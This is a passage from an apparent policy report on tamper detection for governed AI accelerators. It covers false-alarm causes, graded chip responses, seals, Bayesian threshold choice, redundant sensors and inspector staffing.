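Old parts can cause alarms too. A Luna module records a hard tamper if the oscillator that times its tamper circuit fails. Entrust's *Physical Security* lists sensor failure as a tamper event on two of its HSM cards, along with abnormal temperature and abnormal voltage. This design is cautious because a dead sensor raises an alarm instead of going undetected, but false alarms will probably increase as the sensors wear out. Some events have no known cause, and Thales has separate alarm codes for soft and hard tampers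 of "indeterminate cause".

### Technicians

Maintenance staff open enclosures, unplug things and remove parts, as an attacker might. Whether this causes an alarm depends largely on where the designer draws the protected boundary. Thales' *Tamper events*, which covers older Luna models, lists opening the fan bay or removing a fan as a tamper event. On nShield units, the fans and power supplies are outside the boundary, so a technician can replace them freely.

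Replacing the fan tray can trigger a tamper event on two nShield models, because the tray also holds the backup batteries. Someone who cuts the mains power before changing the tray has one hour to fit the new one before a tamper event occurs. If they put the unit on standby instead, there is no time limit. A third model, the 5c 10G, has a separate battery module, so routine fan work does not conflict with tamper detection.

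Payment terminals have a similar problem because both shop staff and thieves move them. According to ID TECH, the SmartPIN K100, a keypad for entering card PINs, has removal detection that staff switch on by entering two passwords. A shopkeeper who moved the keypad without following the procedure would presumably set off the same alarm as a thief.

The first report of a tamper event can also be misleading. On a Luna module, the event resets the card's connection to its server, so the server reports only that the card has disappeared, and nobody can read the cause until the server restarts. An accelerator with a loose contact disappears from its server in much the same way. One event can also produce separate messages from the module's startup program, its firmware and the server's driver, and Thales advises using the timestamps to work out which belong together. This matching needs some tolerance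 because, as Entrust notes, the tamper circuit has its own clock, which may be slightly out of step with the other logs. A repair ticket could therefore appear to start just after the alarm that the repair caused.

| Innocent cause | What the inspectorate sees | Evidence that points to the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Heat or cold in transit | A temperature alarm from before installation | A temperature logger in the crate shows the same extreme at the same time |
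| Flat battery | Lost keys, or an alarm after a power cut | Low-battery warnings in earlier logs; the old battery measures low |
| Botched battery change | Lost keys during a service visit | A ticket for the battery change, and no damage to the enclosure wall |
| Unstable power supply | A voltage alarm | Ordinary servers on the same supply log errors too |
| Failed clock or sensor | An alarm that comes back after each reset | A laboratory finds the dead part and an intact enclosure |
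| Technician opens a lid | A lid or removal alarm | A door record and a ticket that both predate the alarm |

These manuals describe what can set off an alarm but not how often it happens, so they can't replace the example site's invented rate. HSM makers and large banks probably have better figures in their repair and return records, and an inspectorate could ask for them before it approves a design. Those figures would need adjusting, because an HSM sits in a cool cabinet and does far less work than an accelerator.

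### Graded responses

A designer who expects false alarms can make the response depend on how strong the evidence is. A clear published example comes from Silicon Labs, which makes small wireless chips for connected devices. Its *AN1247* (2025) sets out five levels of response that a customer can assign to each source of tamper signals, and reserves levels 3, 5 and 6. The company has since replaced that note with online pages, one of which, *Tamper Responses*, keeps the same levels.

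| Level | Response | Sources at this level by default | Cost of a false trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, ignore | None | Temperature sensor, voltage and digital glitch detectors | None, but a real attack also has no effect |
| 1, interrupt | The main processor receives a signal and can record the event | None | A moment of processing |
| 2, filter | A counter goes up by one, and the processor receives a signal | None | None, unless the counter reaches its limit |
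| 4, reset | The chip restarts | Uncorrectable memory errors, low supply voltage, failed self-tests | Interrupted work |
| 7, erase | The chip erases its permanent settings and can't start again | None | The chip |

Silicon Labs' defaults reflect its low trust in some of its sensors. A glitch detector looks for brief disturbances in voltage or digital signals, and the company warns that such detectors "can see spurious activations" and should not normally trigger a strong response directly. It also says that the temperature sensor is not fully accurate and suits only systems that stay well within their limits. It advises permanent erasure only where the customer can accept losing parts and is highly confident of an attack, for instance after several glitches in a short time.

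The filter at level 2 screens out isolated false triggers. It counts triggers and resets the count to zero at a regular interval, which the customer can set anywhere from 32 milliseconds to about 795 days. The chip takes a stronger action only if the count reaches a limit between 2 and 256 before the reset. Suppose each accelerator at the example site averaged one false trigger a day, at random times. Without a filter, the site would have 100,000 alarms a day. With a limit of two triggers in 1.024 seconds, the chance of a chip reaching the limit in any one interval would be about (1.024 ÷ 86,400)² ÷ 2, or one in 14 billion. Each chip goes through 84,375 intervals a day, so the whole site would have about 0.6 alarms a day.

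This calculation assumes that false triggers are independent, but often they aren't. A failing power supply could cause dozens in a second and get past the filter. All level 2 sources also share one counter, so a warm chip with slightly unstable power could reach the limit even though neither problem would do so alone.

According to Silicon Labs' *Anti-Tamper Configuration*, the settings are also permanent once written, and a customer can't reduce a response below its default level. This stops an attacker from turning the protection down, but an operator who discovered after six months that a limit was too strict would have to keep it or replace the chips. Silicon Labs suggests counting glitches in software as a more flexible alternative. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by running an early batch of accelerators at level 1, where sensors record every trigger without acting on it, for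 a few months before fixing the final levels. The early batch would have weaker protection during that time.

Repairs need an exception to these rules. Silicon Labs chips accept a signed code, valid for a single device, that returns chosen tamper sources to their default levels until the next restart. An engineer can then open a faulty unit without destroying it. If the inspectorate held the signing key, it would know about each of these openings in advance, but the operator would have to wait for a signature before each repair.

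The designer must also decide whether an alarm clears itself. A Luna module recovers from a soft tamper with a restart once the temperature is normal. After a hard tamper, it stays locked by default until the owner's security officer clears the alarm. Owners can choose erasure instead, or only a warning, which Thales doesn't recommend. A latched alarm, which stays on until somebody clears it, ensures that someone looks at the device, but the device stands idle until they do. The operator of a governed accelerator is the party under suspicion and shouldn't be able to clear the alarm alone, so the idle time would include the inspectorate's response time. A sensible compromise is for the accelerator to resume work immediately while the record stays locked until an inspector has read it. The record must be complete, though. The usual Luna commands show only the last tamper event, and listing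 the earlier ones requires a separate diagnostic tool.

### A mark or a dead accelerator

HSM owners can tolerate drastic responses because they keep backups. When an nShield unit resets itself after a tamper event, the owner restores the keys from stored data and a set of administrator cards. A Luna owner can do the same after decommissioning. The false alarm takes some hours of work and leaves the owner without the device for a period. No backup can restore an accelerator that burns out its own circuits. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the example site would lose about $11 million worth of chips to false alarms every year. If the enclosures only kept a mark, each of those chips would need one investigation instead.

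Erasing the key also removes evidence. A 4769 that has erased its device key can no longer sign anything, so its owner can't use the key to show that it is the same card that left the factory. An accelerator that worked this way would leave the inspectorate with a dead board and no cryptographic proof of its identity, just when the operator needed to prove it was genuine. A separate record of the sensor readings that survived the erasure would help honest operators most.

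Even a reversible response can lead to losses if nobody finds the cause. Entrust advises customers to examine an HSM card and its surroundings after a tamper event. If they find a harmless cause, they can restart the card. Otherwise, they should treat it as compromised and destroy it or return it for destruction. This is a reasonable rule for a device full of secret keys, but at the example site it would scrap 73 healthy accelerators a year if one in five false alarms remained unexplained.

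An accelerator could instead erase its keys and stop working, and the inspectorate could issue new keys after examining it. This would work for verification and would protect stolen data. For enforcement, where Petrie and Aarne call for permanent disablement, the false-alarm rate would have to be much lower. The designer could also reserve destruction for clear physical damage to the enclosure and have heat, low voltage and flat batteries trigger a locked record.

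### Passive seals

A passive seal has no battery or electronics, so it can't set off an alarm. It can still break or look broken, and an inspector has to judge which. The nShield units have a holographic foil seal on the lid. Entrust tells customers to check it for cuts, tears and "voiding", the visible change in a security label after someone lifts it. The company also tells them to check that the lid is flush and the vents are undamaged, before installation and at regular intervals afterwards, and to compare the seal with pictures of intact and damaged ones.

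A cut, lifted or stretched seal can have an innocent cause. The edge of a neighbouring server can cut the foil as a technician slides a machine out of the rack. Repeated heating and cooling can weaken the adhesive until a corner lifts. Dust or grease under a label stops it from sticking properly, and a label fitted across an uneven joint can stretch whenever the lid moves. Bad fitting is a particular problem because the damage may take months to appear, and by then it looks like tampering. A dated photograph taken at fitting would help, since it may show the dirt, crease or crooked edge that later caused the damage.

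Ordinary maintenance also disturbs labels. The 4769 has a warning label over its batteries, which is not a security seal, and IBM tells technicians to peel it off carefully so that they can reuse it. If an inspectorate put a security seal there, every battery change would break it. Seals should go on parts that nobody needs to open during the accelerator's life.

Inspection can do damage. Entrust notes that a check may involve taking the hardware security module out of its cabinet to see all its surfaces. Doing this with an accelerator would interrupt its work, risk scraping the seal, and perhaps set off a removal alarm. The nShield Edge, a small portable unit, contains a layer of epoxy resin that would show marks of an attack, but nobody can inspect the resin without breaking the outer seal. A designer who adds a second layer of evidence behind the first should therefore provide a window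 or some other way to see it.

A broken seal is harder to explain than a sensor alarm because it has no timestamp. If inspectors visit once a year and find a torn seal, the tear could have happened on any day since their last visit, and the operator has to search a year of repair records for a possible cause. More frequent visits shorten the search but mean more handling.

Inspectors will misjudge some intact seals. If they wrongly doubted one in 1,000, a yearly check of 100,000 sealed accelerators would produce 100 false alarms, on top of any from sensors. Sealing whole racks of 72 accelerators instead would reduce the number of seals to about 1,400 and the false alarms from misreading to one or two a year. But the inspectorate would then have to verify all 72 accelerators again for each doubtful seal.

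## Choosing an alarm threshold when tampering is rare

A tamper sensor raises an alarm when its reading passes a threshold. With a low threshold, it catches almost all tampering but also reacts to ordinary faults such as failed fans and ageing batteries. Raising the threshold prevents most of these false alarms but lets some tampering go undetected. The right setting depends on how well the sensor distinguishes tampering from ordinary faults and on how rare tampering is.

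### Bayes' rule and the base-rate fallacy

A laboratory can measure how often a sensor raises an alarm when someone tampers with a chip. An inspectorate with an alarm in front of it needs the reverse: the chance that someone has tampered with the chip, given the alarm. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, converts one into the other. In words, the chance that an alarm is real equals the number of real alarms to expect divided by the number of all alarms to expect, real and false. In symbols, T means that someone has tampered with the chip, A means that the chip has raised an alarm, and the vertical bar means "given":

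P(T | A) = P(A | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(A | T) × P(T) + P(A | not T) × P(not T)]

P(T) is the base rate, also called the prior because it is the estimate before any alarm. P(A | T) is the detection rate, and P(A | not T) is the false-alarm rate. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detection and false-alarm rates without considering P(T).

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the base-rate problem to computer security. He begins with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

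Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. If the detector catches every break-in and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of break-ins, 58% of its alarms are real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms are real. So the false-alarm rate affects the share of real alarms far more than the detection rate does. Several of the detectors whose test results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for his imagined network. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

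### The example site

The example site has 365 false tamper alarms a year. Suppose a cheating operator would tamper with 50 of the site's chips in a year, the sensors would detect each case with probability 0.9, and the prior probability that the site cheats is 1 in 100. On average, one in 100 such sites cheats. Together, the 100 sites produce 36,500 false alarms and 45 real ones a year, so about one alarm in 800 is real.

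The false-alarm rate is one in 100,000, the same as in Axelsson's better case, where two-thirds of alarms were real. But he assumed a much higher base rate of two break-ins per 100,000 events, while the 100 sites have one tampered chip for every 73 million chip-days.

With a false-alarm rate 100 times lower, the 100 sites would produce 365 false alarms and 45 real ones, so about one alarm in nine would be real. The table shows the same calculation for other priors.

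| Prior chance that the site cheats | Share of alarms that are real, at 365 false alarms a year | Share that are real, at 3.65 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 82 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 82 | 55% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 17 | 86% |
| Certain | 1 in 9 | 92% |

At the original rate, eight out of nine alarms would be false even if the inspectorate knew for certain that the site was cheating, so intelligence about the operator could not make a single alarm convincing. A site's yearly total of alarms is more informative, because a cheating site would have more of them, and an inspectorate can test it separately.

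The inspectorate learns little from a chip that raises no alarm. Before the year began, the chance that someone would tamper with any particular chip was one in 200,000. A year without an alarm lowers this to about one in two million, but it was already negligible.

### Who sets the prior

The prior of 1 in 100 is invented, and nobody has records of tampering with governed accelerators to measure the real figure. Axelsson calls his own base rates subjective and suggests replacing them with observed frequencies or a model of how intruders behave. A national regulator could eventually estimate the rate from its record of past violations. An international inspectorate would find this harder, because a rival government might put the chance of cheating at 1 in 2 and the host government at 1 in 10,000, and an official figure for each country would amount to an accusation.

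The inspectorate can avoid choosing a prior by publishing a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of an alarm if someone tampered with the chip divided by the chance if nobody did. Governments would then agree on the strength of the evidence even if their priors led them to different conclusions. At the example site, the chance of an alarm over a year is 0.9 for a tampered chip and 0.00365 for an untampered one, so the ratio is about 247. Each government can multiply its own prior odds by 247, so odds of one in 200,000 become roughly one in 800, as before.

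Unlike the base rate of a disease, the base rate of tampering also depends on operators' choices. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the opponent acts strategically. An inspectorate that raised its threshold because cheating was rare might make cheating more attractive and therefore more common. The prior should therefore estimate how operators will behave under the chosen threshold.

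### Trading misses for false alarms

Suppose a sensor's daily readings on an untampered chip follow a bell curve, and tampering raises one day's reading by about 5.5 standard deviations (a measure of the curve's spread). The inspectorate can set the alarm threshold at any reading. The table gives the results for five settings, with a prior probability of tampering of 1 in 100.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above normal | False alarms per chip-day | False alarms a year | Tampered chips caught, out of 50 | Share of alarms that are real |
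|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 3,650 | 48 | 1 in 7,600 |
| 4.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 365 | 45 | 1 in 800 |
| 4.8 | 1 in 1 million | 37 | 39 | 1 in 94 |
| 5.2 | 1 in 10 million | 3.7 | 32 | 1 in 12 |
| 5.6 | 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 24 | 2 in 5 |

Raising the threshold from 4.3 to 5.2 removes 99% of the false alarms but also loses 13 of the 45 true detections. The higher threshold probably suits an inspectorate looking for large-scale cheating, since the remaining 32 detections would still expose the operator. It does not suit an owner guarding model weights, because the chance of catching a thief who tampers with a single chip would fall from 90% to 64%.

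The figures for the highest thresholds may be unreliable, because real sensors drift and break and so produce extreme readings more often than a bell curve predicts. Measuring a rate of one in 100 million directly would be slow, since the example site would have one false alarm in almost three years.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. It runs from a threshold that never raises an alarm, where both rates are 0%, to one that always does, where both are 100%. A detector that raised alarms at random would lie on the straight line between these two points. Useful detectors lie above this line, and the best come close to the corner where the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 0%.

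A real monitor can catch every violation and still be useless because it raises too many false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the electric current an accelerator draws with recordings of its declared work. When the recordings covered only one type of work, the monitor caught every instance of undeclared work running alongside the declared work. But it was also in alarm for 99.97% of the time when the accelerators were idle, as they had been declared to be.

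Changing the threshold moves the inspectorate to a different point on the same ROC curve, while a better test has a higher curve. When the distributions of innocent and tampered readings are both known, the Neyman-Pearson test has the highest possible curve, meaning that no other test catches more tampering at the same false-alarm rate. The inspectorate calculates the likelihood ratio for each reading and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a cutoff, which it sets to produce the false-alarm rate it is willing to accept.

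The Neyman-Pearson test can raise an alarm for very low readings even when a violation raises the average reading. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a monograph on the mathematics of inspection, gives an example in which a violation raises the average by one standard deviation and doubles the spread. The wider spread makes very low readings more likely after a violation. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Neyman-Pearson test catches 40% of violations, compared with 37% for the more intuitive test, which flags only high readings. Tampering might likewise push a mesh's resistance in either direction, so a sensor that looks only for a rise would detect less tampering at the same false-alarm rate.

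### Putting a price on each error

The Neyman-Pearson test needs no prior and no estimate of the damage from a miss, only an agreed false-alarm rate. This suits a treaty, because the parties may find it easier to agree on four false alarms a year than on how likely each of them is to cheat. Someone still has to choose the rate, and Avenhaus and Krieger note that statisticians usually use 0.01 or 0.05. Nuclear accounting also starts from an agreed false-alarm probability for each time the books are balanced. At the example site, checking every chip once a year at 0.05 would produce 5,000 false alarms.

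A more principled method is to weigh the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed tampering. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts both the cost of running a detector and the damage from the attacks it misses. If each false alarm leads to one investigation that settles the matter, and missing a tampered chip is as bad as 100 investigations, the best threshold in the table above is 5.2, with 3.7 false alarms a year. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 investigations, the best threshold is 4.8, and if it is as bad as 10,000, the best is 4.3. The example site's original rate is therefore sensible only if a missed chip is roughly 10,000 times as bad as an investigation. These figures also depend on the prior. If the site were ten times as likely to cheat, a miss as bad as 1,000 investigations would justify the threshold of 4.3.

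A false accusation can do much more harm than a wasted investigation. The accused state may expel the inspectors, other states may stop believing them, and a government may retaliate for a violation that never happened. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes checks that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres. In another version of the text, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, he points out that inspectors can't tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from evasion, a flipped bit or a mistake in the checking software. He argues that the agreement will soon collapse if the inspectorate treats every bug as a violation, and cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning. But he also warns that cheaters have less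 to fear if they know inspectors will accept a malfunction as an excuse.

Setting separate thresholds for investigating and accusing resolves this dilemma. If a false accusation causes a loss of F and leaving a real violation unanswered causes a loss of M, an accusation is worth making only when the chance that the violation is real exceeds F ÷ (F + M). That threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal and 90% if a false accusation is nine times as bad. The same formula works for investigations. If a needless investigation causes a loss of one unit and a missed violation a loss of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. An alarm with a 1-in-800 chance of being real just justifies an investigation but falls far short of justifying an accusation.

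The threshold also affects whether an operator chooses to cheat or comply. Avenhaus and Krieger model this with a single inspection during a period and an operator that gains from undetected cheating, is penalized if caught, and loses something from every false alarm. If the false-alarm probability is very low, the inspection misses cheating so often that cheating is worthwhile. If it is very high, an honest operator faces false alarms so often that complying loses some of its advantage. Depending on the operator's gains and losses, only a middle range of false-alarm probabilities may deter cheating, or none may.

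Avenhaus and Krieger examine what happens if the inspectorate chooses the false-alarm probability first and announces it credibly. Where deterrence is possible, the inspectorate does best by choosing a value at which the operator complies. This is a reason to publish the rate, though the inspectorate need not publish the sensor settings behind it. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that nobody has yet used the method in practice, because it requires knowing both sides' gains and losses. Still, their analysis casts doubt on the assumption that a lower threshold always deters more.

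### Two sensors and one cooling failure

An inspectorate can avoid much of the trade-off by combining signals. Suppose that each accelerator has two sensors, each with a false-alarm rate of one per 100,000 chip-days, and that an alarm counts only if both trip on the same day. If their faults are independent, the rates multiply to one false alarm per 10 billion chip-days. The example site would have one every 274 years, so almost every alarm would be real. However, the sensors would catch a tampered chip with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so they would miss about ten of the 50 tampered chips, compared with five for a single sensor.

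An inspectorate that wants fewer misses could install three sensors and count an alarm only when at least two trip. Counting an alarm from either of two sensors would make misses rarer still, but it would double the false alarms compared with a single sensor.

All of this depends on independence, which a shared cause can destroy. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that these can cancel the benefit of redundancy. They also note that the nuclear industry has led the study of such failures since the 1970s. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has found that an increased potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk from a deficiency at a reactor.

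The simplest way to allow for shared causes is to assume that a fixed fraction of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also trips the other sensor. If the fraction is 1%, the site has 3.65 double false alarms a year, which is 100 times fewer than with a single sensor but 1,000 times more than if the two sensors' false alarms were independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Tampered chips caught, out of 50 | Share of alarms that are real |
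|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 365 | 45 | 1 in 800 |
| Either of two sensors | 730 | 49 to 50 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Both of two, independent | 0.004 | 40 to 41 | 99% |
| Two of three, independent | 0.01 | 48 to 49 | 98% |
| Both of two, 1% of faults shared | 3.7 | 40 to 41 | 1 in 10 |
| Both of two, 10% of faults shared | 37 | 40 to 41 | 1 in 91 |

A cooling failure shows how badly an inspectorate can err by assuming that two sensors give false alarms independently. Suppose that one sensor measures temperature and the other measures the resistance of the mesh, which also changes with temperature. A pump fails, and both sensors trip on 1,000 accelerators within an hour. The inspectorate would expect one double false alarm in 274 years, so it would conclude that an attack was virtually certain. With two pump failures a year, the site would have 2,000 double false alarms a year, and only about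 one double alarm in 5,000 would be real.

Grouping by cause turns the 1,000 alarms into one event, as with power and network outages. But a real pump failure doesn't rule out tampering with some of the chips, so inspectors could examine a random sample of them. If 50 of the 1,000 chips had signs of tampering that an examination would find, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 50.

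Firmware is a shared cause of false alarms that operators can control. If both sensors report through the same firmware, a faulty update can change every reading at the site overnight. An operator can install the update on 1,000 accelerators first and wait a few days, leaving the other 99,000 unaffected. The 1,000 accelerators would normally produce one false alarm every 100 days, so even two alarms on the first day would suggest that the update was faulty.

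Designers can also choose sensors that have little in common, such as a mesh in the enclosure and a record of who opened the door to the room. Giving them separate power supplies, controllers and suppliers leaves them with even less in common. Counting signs is a poor way to judge the strength of the evidence, because several signs can have the same cause. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, whose measurements would be tested for several signs of undeclared computing. Declared work might run too slowly, the chips might draw more power than the work needs, or their physical signature might look wrong. A single failing server could show all of these signs.

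Misses may not be independent either. The 0.81 figure assumes that the second sensor has an independent chance to catch what the first one missed. If both miss the same kinds of interference, the second sensor adds less evidence than the multiplication suggests. Similarly, the 45 catches out of 50 assume that each chip is a separate trial, but a cheater would probably use the same method on all of them, so the sensors might catch nearly all or nearly none.

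### A cheap screen and a precise check

Testing in two stages is another way to combine evidence. The sensors screen all 100,000 accelerators, and only the ones that raise an alarm get a slower, more accurate check. In Axelsson's medical example, if the errors in the two tests were independent, a person who tested positive twice would have about a 50% chance of having the disease, up from 1% after one positive test.

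At the example site, the more accurate check might be a remote one. The inspectorate could compare the sensor log with the temperature of neighbouring equipment, read the repair tickets and ask the accelerator to sign a test message. Suppose this check clears 99% of the innocent accelerators and confirms 95% of the tampered ones. Fewer than four of the 365 false alarms a year would remain, and a cheating site's 45 real alarms would fall to about 43. Roughly one in ten of the remaining alarms would be real, which is almost the same improvement as a sensor with a false-alarm rate 100 times lower would give.

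If the inspectorate then examines the remaining accelerators by hand with the same accuracy, false findings fall to about one in 27 years. A finding confirmed at all three stages has a 92% chance of being real. This barely passes the 90% test for an accusation, and only if the prior of 1 in 100 is right.

Screening first saves money because it limits use of the expensive test. If a remote check costs $1,000, checking the 365 false alarms costs $365,000 a year. Checking every accelerator once would cost $100 million and wrongly flag 1,000 of them. The inspectorate also needs enough staff to keep up with the alarms from the screen.

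The screen can have a low threshold because the later stages remove most false alarms but can't recover a tampered chip that the screen has missed. Lowering the threshold from 4.3 to 3.7 would raise the number of tampered chips caught after the remote check from about 43 to 46. It would also increase remote checks from 365 to 3,650 a year, which would cost about $3.3 million more.

The stages have to fail for different reasons, just as two sensors must. An overheated accelerator may trip its sensor and then be unable to sign the test message because of heat damage. The signing check also adds no evidence if the sensor trip has already erased the key. Comparing the accelerator's temperature with temperatures nearby would still work.

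Each stage also takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that, in computer networks, responding to every signal is costly when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. For a governed accelerator, waiting allows time for evidence of an innocent cause to appear, such as a neighbouring server reporting the same heat. A delay of a few days does little harm to verification but is dangerous if someone may be copying model weights, so the accelerator could suspend sensitive work during the check and resume once it passes.

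## Staffing the alarms: workload and alarm fatigue

The 365 false alarms a year at the example site also need people to investigate them. If two inspectors each spend two days on an alarm, one day examining the accelerator and one day going through repair records and writing up the finding, the work takes 1,460 person-days a year. An inspector has about 210 working days a year after weekends, holidays, leave and training, so the site would need about seven full-time inspectors. On an average weekday, nearly three pairs of inspectors would be at work there.

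### From alarms to posts

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Alarms a year | Person-days | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inspectors, two days each | 365 | 1,460 | 7 |
| One inspector, one day | 365 | 365 | 1.7 |
| Two days of travel added to each visit | 365 | 2,920 | 14 |
| False-alarm rate ten times higher | 3,650 | 14,600 | 70 |
| False-alarm rate ten times lower | 37 | 146 | 0.7 |
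| Half a day's remote check first, which clears 99% | 365 | about 200 | 1 |

The remote check saves almost as much labour as a sensor that is ten times better, and an inspectorate could probably introduce the check sooner. Travel doubles the work if inspectors fly in for every alarm. At one alarm a day, stationing them near the site would be cheaper.

Seven posts would just cover the average load, but alarms that arrive at random sometimes bunch together, and a team with no slack never catches up. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that visits vary a good deal in length, gives an average wait of three to four working days with eight posts and less than one day with ten. Three or four days is too long for an inspectorate guarding model weights, which would also want somebody on watch at all hours. That takes about five posts even if no alarm ever comes.

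The closest comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 they worked over 14,000 calendar days in the field on more than 3,000 verification activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is between four and five days per activity, so four person-days per alarm is a plausible guess. The example site would need about a tenth of the agency's field days, and ten such sites would need more than the agency works worldwide. The comparison is rough because calendar days may include weekends.

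The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 activities at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 2025, according to its latest yearly statement, as reported in Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. That averages about two visits a year per location, while the example site would get one a day. The agency also verified more than 24,000 seals that year, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Checking a seal on every accelerator at the example site once a year would be four times that work, though sealing whole racks would cut it to about 6%.

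The IAEA can plan most of its inspection work. Its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) describes how staff work out the routes by which each state could obtain weapons material, then assign more frequent and intensive checks to routes that are short or involve sensitive material. For almost all the states under this revised method, the expected number of yearly field activities stayed the same or fell, in line with the need to keep within existing resources. An inspectorate that answers alarms has less control over its workload, because a bad batch of batteries can set off enough false alarms to use up a year's budget in a month. It could still set priorities in a similar way, sending its people first to the accelerators where tampering would do most harm.

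### Alarm fatigue in experiments and at work

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to answer alarms more slowly, less carefully or not at all after many false ones. Psychologists have also called it the cry-wolf effect. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of computer security research, defines it partly by results, such as when the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision exceeds what the site tolerates. An inspectorate could track that share every month without relying on staff to report their own fatigue.

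In the best-known laboratory result, from *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), volunteers worked on another task while alarms of differing reliability went off. About nine in ten answered alarms roughly in proportion to the share that were real, and the rest tended to answer all of them or none. At the example site, where one alarm in 800 is real, people who responded in proportion would answer almost none. Inspectors' procedures require them to answer, so any fatigue would more likely show up in how carefully they look once they arrive. Each of the seven inspectors would attend about 104 alarms a year and meet a real one about once in eight years.

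In 2015, Bonafide and colleagues reported on 210 hours of video of nurses at work in a children's hospital, during which patient monitors raised about 5,000 alarms. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The study measured behaviour, so it is stronger evidence than a survey, but the nurses were not randomly assigned to noisy or quiet shifts. Those with more alarms may have responded more slowly because they had sicker patients and more to do.

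Air traffic control is a counterexample. Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned American controllers of a possible collision, 45% of which were false. Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no sign that the unanswered ones were real or that responses were slower. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could judge the danger themselves from radar, so false alerts did little harm. Inspectors with temperature records, repair tickets and door logs on the same screen would be in a similar position, whereas inspectors who received only the word "breach" would be closer to the volunteers in the laboratory.

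### Security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computer networks for attacks, mostly by sorting alerts from automatic detectors. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts came from real attacks, a worse ratio than at the example site. Another 49% were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason.

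That 49% matters for tamper alarms because better sensors would not remove it. Radiation portal monitors, which scan vehicles at border crossings, have the same problem. They are working correctly when they raise an alarm over the natural radioactivity in cat litter or ceramic tiles, or over a passenger who recently had medical treatment with a radioactive substance. Officers then take the vehicle aside and identify the radioactive material with a hand-held instrument. Similarly, a tamper sensor is working correctly when it raises an alarm because a technician opened an enclosure to replace a fan, and only information from outside the sensor can clear that alarm.

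Most other figures about SOCs are self-reported. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a 2026 Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to deal with them, who investigated 37%. That is about 230 investigated alerts per person per day, or two minutes each. Seven inspectors at the example site would have four person-days for each alarm, so monotony would be a bigger problem for them than volume. In Lemon's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier, and 62% encountered them frequently or very frequently.

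Vendors that sell detection or automation products paid for both surveys. The answers are believable, but they record what people remember about their workload, not how often they missed an attack. *CORTEX* (2025) illustrates the danger with the American retailer Target, where thieves took customer data despite alerts from a security vendor, but one breach cannot show how often fatigue leads to a missed attack.

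According to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the number of incidents handled has been the measure SOCs report most often for ten years running, and 70% of respondents named it this year. An inspectorate could easily copy this habit, but judging staff by the number of alarms they close would reward them for closing alarms quickly. The share of closures that a second team confirms would be a better measure, though more expensive.

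### Grouping, ranking and rotation

Grouping alarms by cause saves the most work when a fault is widespread. For the pump failure that trips 1,000 accelerators, separate investigations would take 4,000 person-days, or nearly three years for a team of seven, while confirming the cause and sampling 60 chips would take about 240 person-days. However, inspectors may wrongly blame the pump for unrelated alarms that happened at the same time. They can limit this risk by stating in advance which accelerators the failed pump cooled and treating any alarm outside that set separately.

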